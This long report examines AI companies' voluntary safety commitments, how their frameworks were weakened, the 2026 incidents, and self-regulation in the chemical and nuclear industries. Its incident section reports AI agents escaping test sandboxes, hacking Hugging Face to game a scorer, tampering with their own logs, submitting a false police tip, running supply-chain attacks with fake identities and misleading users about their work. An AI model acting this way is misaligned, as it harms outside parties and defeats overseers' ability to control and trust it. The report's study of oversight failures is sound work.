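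Several companies published accounts of how they had kept the commitments, and the researchers disagreed with parts of these accounts. Meta said it had shared information by releasing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its programme for rewarding people who find software flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. The researchers scored generously elsewhere, giving Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

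It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories scored an average of 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, their higher scores partly reflect what they would have done without the commitments.

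### How the safety frameworks changed

Since 2023, companies have put their more detailed promises in safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. In such a commitment, a company promises to respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Twelve companies published frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

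Many of the promises in these frameworks are too vague to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The comparison is harsh because aviation has had decades to develop its methods, but a company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would still score 54 percent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they kept their word.

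The newest study, Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), compares twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the newer one, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. A change counted only if it altered one of six things: the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Replacing "will" with "may", for example, counted as a weakening.

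Of the 306 existing commitments that companies changed in this way, they weakened, removed or moved 230 (75 percent). They also added 173 new ones.

| Company | Pairs compared | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
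| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

(The rows add up to 307 changed commitments, one more than the study's total.)

The 75 percent figure excludes new commitments. If every new commitment counts as an improvement, the share of changes for the worse falls to 48 percent, largely because of Meta's 57 additions. Without Meta, it is 55 percent. The frameworks therefore became longer while many of their existing promises became weaker. These percentages don't show whether the additions make up for the weakened promises, because every change has the same weight. Microsoft's move from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve counted as much as the loss of a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

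The coding also involved judgement. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the share of changes counted as weakening from 75 to 70 percent. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments and found weakening in 77 and 78 percent of the changes, compared with 85 percent in the study's final codes. The exact share therefore depends on the coder, but most changes would probably count as weakening whoever coded them.

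Zhu also checked whether companies told readers what they had changed. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions. In their published explanations, the other six companies did not fully identify 64 percent of their changes and omitted 30 percent altogether. Companies were less likely to fully explain changes that weakened their commitments than changes that strengthened them, but they omitted both kinds about equally often. This suggests that companies were vague about weakened commitments more than they concealed them, though Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

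Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is one example of this vagueness. Its earlier framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new version referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta went further in March 2025 and replaced its framework without a new version number. The replacement covered models that exceed the frontier but no longer those that match it.

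### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most discussed change concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, from May 2025, covered what would happen if a model in training proved as capable as one that already required stronger security under the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and until it had established that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

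Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a promise that depends on competitors. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In that case, Anthropic says it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

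The old clause required Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals were doing. The new clause ends the duty to delay when a rival gets close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, so an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach.

Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable" in the current environment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its promise is the collective action problem that Schiff described. This is better evidence for his argument than the count of changed clauses, which doesn't show why companies changed them.

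A company can reasonably refuse to bear the expense of restraint alone, since one company's restraint only partly reduced the danger in Gan's model of the race. But a safety system that relies on voluntary promises needs companies to keep them even when doing so is expensive.

Anthropic had already softened an earlier promise. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. The 2024 version instead required it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when it could not immediately implement required safeguards. It also let the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve quicker measures, provided those measures gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's explanation.

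Anthropic changed the clause publicly in 2026, before its models reached the higher danger levels that most worried the company, rather than secretly violating it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for its openness but argued that it had broken promises that others had relied on, making future cooperation harder. Holden Karnofsky, who supported the change from inside Anthropic, considered specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals.

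thezvi reports that Anthropic credits its old policy with somewhat stronger safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that later entered state law. A voluntary promise can therefore influence rivals and legislators even if the company eventually drops it.

Other companies have tied their promises to what their competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's allows it to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors when deciding whether to release it. If several companies follow such rules, the least careful of them can lower the standard for the rest.

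### Changes that may be improvements

Some changes counted as weakenings may reflect better knowledge. Meta's earlier framework barred the release of a model rated "high" risk while the company worked to reduce the risk. The April 2026 version allows release if the company has strong evidence that its safeguards resist attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. In its change log, Meta describes the measure as changing from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

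A model with effective safeguards may well be safe to release, so a framework that takes safeguards into account is more accurate than one based only on the unprotected model. But Meta itself judges whether the safeguards work, so the new rule's reliability depends on the quality of Meta's testing.

Dropping a numerical limit may not matter much either. xAI had required its models to have a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of honesty, but in June 2026 it replaced this limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. The new criteria are harder to check, but the old limit would have allowed a model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time.

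Regulation can also lead a company to weaken a promise to the legal minimum. Microsoft changed the reviews of its framework from every six months to every twelve, saying it did so "to align with regulatory obligations". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. In Zhu's sample, 78 percent of changes weakened a commitment before the requirement took effect, and 72 percent did afterward. The sample is too small to measure the law's effect. Companies can still weaken their commitments if they publish and justify the change. To answer Schiff's complaint about unenforceable commitments, a law would need to set minimum requirements that companies cannot revise.

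### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' practices more broadly. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence. Each graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

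| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
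| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Every company received its lowest grade, or joint lowest, on existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four received a lower grade and only Meta received a higher one. The Future of Life Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

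The Future of Life Institute, which issued the grades, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long favoured aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent members of its panel share its concerns.

Some of the indicators reflect that position. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists this statement among its own projects. Another covers how a company engages with proposed safety regulations, so a careful company that opposed a particular bill could lose marks for its politics. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, so readers cannot work out how much these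 ones affected a grade.

The finding about pause promises is more reliable than the grades because readers can check it against the frameworks. For Anthropic, at least, they can see the retreat by comparing the old and new wording, without relying on the panel.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. It argued that those customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to judging Mistral as if it controlled every use of its models, but it does not explain why Mistral, which still decides which models to release, has published no safety framework.

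The grades also depend on how much companies disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while the other four companies did not. xAI had answered for earlier editions, so its fall from a D to an F may be partly because it chose to reveal less. The institute acknowledges that it cannot always separate poor transparency from poor practice. It also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

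A company can attract criticism by being more open than its rivals. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing of its models related to their internal use, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute criticised OpenAI for leaving that period largely unassessed. The other companies disclosed too little for anyone to know whether they did the same.

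## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about companies' own controls

Studies of companies' published promises depend on what the companies choose to disclose. Evidence from the incidents of 2026 depends less on disclosure, because in several of them an AI agent did something to an outsider, who could notice it or at least confirm it later. Most of the incidents happened during tests, which companies often run with some safeguards switched off to find out what a model can do.

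### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, in computer environments that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents exchanged messages without permission, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident at OpenAI's request. They identified 1,200 agents that had used an improvised message board and 700 that joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

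Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some refused to take part. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also tampered with the records of their own actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 93 percent of the problems discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to beat.

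OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, security staff began investigating an outage that agents had caused, but those leading the response did not understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and extended their access over the next two days.

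Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to its own agents, which had meanwhile gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and disclosed the connection a day later.

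OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. The software covered many training runs but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate benefits from hindsight because the company used the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The gap in coverage is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had a suitable tool and didn't use it while testing hacking ability under reduced safeguards.

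The outside review does not establish why OpenAI reacted so slowly. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work. METR nevertheless praised OpenAI for providing about 1,300 transcripts, calling this an excellent precedent. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

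The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the General Assembly, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* on 21 September 2026. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried about how companies train agents, because it found that an agent can come out of training with its own goals, deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what it has done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty about one as reassuring.

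Schiff's monitors could deal with the first problem fairly easily, since an inspector can check whether a company has isolated its tests and switched on its alarms. The second is much harder, because nobody can tell just by inspecting a model how it will behave in a situation its developers never thought to test.

### Government websites and a false murder tip

In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into his government's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the United Nations found OpenAI's agents had used similar methods on its website, though neither case was as extensive as the attack on Hugging Face.

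By October, critics in the United States were calling for more regulation amid concern about agents interfering with federal websites and health data, as described in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), an AP story carried in the Los Angeles Times. According to the same story, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models in September.

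In its first disclosure, on 30 July, Anthropic said its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to break out of the test environment, and the fault lay mainly with the people who set up the test.

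The earliest of these cases dated from April, but Anthropic began looking for them only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, which is a good argument for requiring companies to report incidents. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that there were four cases, all from tests built by the same partner, and that Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

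The company published a second set of cases on 9 October, the day after Schiff spoke. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled in the form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, and submitted it.

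Anthropic had told the model not to create or log in to accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything that could have destructive consequences. It had not specifically forbidden submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, a Greek account of the report. The tip went to the site's spam folder and never reached investigators.

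In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

The incident in Philadelphia did little harm, but the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it. Anthropic had discovered it on 28 September. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

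| Case | Who noticed first | Time until the company knew | Time from then to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Claude models enter outside systems, from April | Anthropic | About 3 months | 7 days |
| Claude sends the police a false tip, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days | 11 days |

In all three cases, the company took much longer to find out what its models had done than to publish it. (The first row's count starts at the break-in, though OpenAI staff had seen warning signs six weeks earlier.) The main failure in these cases was therefore in monitoring rather than candour, but the table omits any cases that companies kept quiet.

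As a technology company, Hugging Face could investigate an attack and announce it whether or not OpenAI wanted it to. The Philadelphia police had a message in a spam folder, with the sender's name and contact details left blank, so any damage to Anthropic's reputation depended entirely on the company finding and admitting the mistake.

### When companies held back

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and safety work. By 26 August, some research was slowly resuming under tighter controls, but the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said this had caused significant costs and delays.

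It also now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In May, OpenAI staff saw an agent use the internet without permission, but training continued. In September, the company halted training of its most powerful models after an agent evaded its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, which was trivial compared with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had evidently become more willing to act on early warnings.

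OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a week later in a separate decision. The model wrote better than its predecessor and handled complex jobs by itself, and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without checking with them, even using outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model that respects its limits and one that keeps working when a task gets hard.

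OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of its own standards, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, since customers dislike a model that lies about its work. The delay was also short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December, when Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported on its hacking ability.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control the company introduced that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they take effect. In its October report, the company announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This goes further than fixing the instruction that had failed to rule out submitting forms. Anthropic suspended access even though doing so probably makes some tests less realistic, since many customers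 use agents online.

The companies adopted all these measures after something had gone wrong, either in the outside world or in a test. Many industries learn this way, and the companies did learn. But nobody outside the companies can require them to keep the measures in place. OpenAI decides when its largest training run is safe to start, and Anthropic can reconnect its tests to the internet at any time.

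It is also hard to know how the companies would have acted without government scrutiny. When OpenAI shelved its model, the White House was about to host the signing of the accord and a Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue agents. The threat of legislation may have prompted some of the caution that Schiff wants to require by law.

### The British test of GPT-6 Astra

Incidents show that controls can fail but not how often they do, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tests ended without trouble. Controlled experiments can measure a failure rate, but only under the experiment's conditions.

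On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a test it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. The institute placed the model in a simulated internet, gave it a security task that covered only certain systems, and counted how often the model attacked software outside the task. It looked in particular for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

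Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that the model completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

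The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models in the test never asked for permission.

OpenAI had meanwhile built its own test based on the Hugging Face incident. It measures whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the result as one sign that Astra is the company's "most aligned model". The two tests rank the models in opposite orders.

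| Model | Completed an unauthorised supply chain attack (AI Security Institute) | Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | No figure given |

Both results can be correct, because the tests use different tasks and count different things. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour it learned about in July but not a related one. The institute said that past incidents help evaluators find similar failures, but warned that finding new kinds is an urgent and unsolved problem. A customer who read only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits, so the comparison is a strong argument for testing by someone other than the developer.

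The institute obtained the 29.2 percent figure with the filters designed to block cyberattacks switched off, so it does not describe public use of the model. In a separate experiment after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The institute's conditions are closer to those of a company's internal tests, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

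The institute's main reservation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour as a result. This could have raised or lowered the figure, since a model might be bolder when no real system is at stake or more careful when it detects a test. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute judged it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

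### What employees say

Employees can see unreleased models and internal arguments that outsiders cannot. But those who resign or speak to reporters are not a random sample, and a forecast about AI is different from an observation about how a company works.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The extinction warning is mostly a judgement about future systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk.

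David Robinson's criticism bears more directly on self-policing. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders rely on to judge its models. He had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. The pause in training supports OpenAI's reply, while the missed warnings in May and July support Robinson's criticism. His description of the culture does not establish whether the pause or the missed warnings were more typical of the company.

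On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report does not establish what most employees think, but it suggests that the summer's repairs had not ended the problem.

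Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's point about internal models is well founded, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A law that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered that model.

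### Investigations and lawsuits

Several authorities have acted, mostly under laws that were not written for AI. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry on 10 September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". By the end of the month, OpenAI also faced a lawsuit asking a court to stop its agents from hacking again. The company called the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

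California has brought a civil suit against OpenAI. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese summary of NBC News reporting, says the state accuses the company of knowingly testing risky models in an insecure environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 of those cases public.

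A court has to decide whether these accusations are true, and many of the unpublished cases may have been minor. But if the numbers are right, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. That would weaken the favourable impression OpenAI made with its quick announcement in July and support Schiff's view that someone outside the company needs a right to information.

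The suits also show that a company can face legal consequences without a new federal law. But the suits, like the Federal Trade Commission's possible action over the accord, come only after the fact. Whether a federal rule would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face is much less certain. A rule requiring working monitors on every test of hacking ability might well have prevented it, if OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning is roughly right. A duty to report unauthorised internet access could have alerted an agency in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they were seeing and the agency had understood it better than they did.

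Government expertise does not guarantee effective controls. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute had been testing models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most of the cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute was monitoring its systems and published what it found, but its controls had failed in much the same way as those of the companies whose models it was testing.

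## How self-policing worked in other industries

AI companies have been making formal safety promises for only about three years. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, aircraft manufacturers and social media companies have policed themselves, wholly or partly, for much longer.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all of its members, about 180 companies, to take part.

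The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and could technically comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member but had never expelled one for breaking the codes, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish each other.

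Like Responsible Care, the White House accord calls for management arrangements rather than results and lets each company set its own standard. It adds an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked in the 1990s.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the business scholars King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the federal government every year, so they could compare members with non-members. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit. They then tracked how each company's emissions changed relative to that estimate.

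Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, but that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up emissions reductions and weaker evidence that it slowed them.

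The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

Later research using other methods reached a harsher conclusion about pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used statistical techniques designed to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join. It found that members' plants polluted 15.9 percent more than equivalent plants owned by non-members.

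The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

This may be because an accident can wreck a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, self-policing in AI should also work worst when the people harmed are outside the company.

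Critics' findings led to changes. The industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member also needed third-party certification.

The certificates seem to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they are discouraging for the accord, whose main outside check is the external auditor. An auditor who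 tests whether an AI company's controls stop a model from misbehaving might achieve more than one who certifies that the company has a management system.

The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry as a whole. This does not show that the programme made members safer, because companies that join may differ from those that do not.

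### Nuclear operators and their peers

The most admired example of self-policing is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence, and that the federal regulator should also prescribe strict standards.

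After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, another presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. According to the commission's 2011 report, about 20 INPO inspectors visited each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant, watched its operators deal with simulated emergencies, and graded the plant from 1 to 5.

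Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A plant that received a 5 had to shut down, though no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s.

Insurance added to the peer pressure on nuclear operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that operators must hold at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and that only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited provides it. This industry-owned insurer charges lower premiums for plants with good INPO grades. According to the oil spill commission, it would quickly consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO. Membership is nominally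 voluntary, but a utility that left could lose insurance that the law requires.

Federal law also makes operators share the cost of each other's accidents. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, every operator owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a strong reason to care how that plant is run. The law also caps the industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion, so operators would not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

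The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects plants itself and can close them. INPO keeps its reports confidential but tells the NRC about serious problems. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting widespread failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner did not respond adequately to repeated letters and inspections, and the NRC then ordered the plant to shut. In 1988, nine years after its founding, INPO criticised the plan for restarting the plant so severely that several top executives lost their jobs. The episode established INPO's reputation.

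The commission reported that American plants had become more efficient, had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and had cut radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level. Dale Klein, an NRC commissioner, attributed much of the improvement to INPO in a speech that Occupational Health & Safety (2009) published. His opinion is some evidence that INPO helped, because a regulator has little reason to flatter a private body that does similar work.

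The nuclear record is still weaker evidence than the chemical studies. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its rules in the same years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

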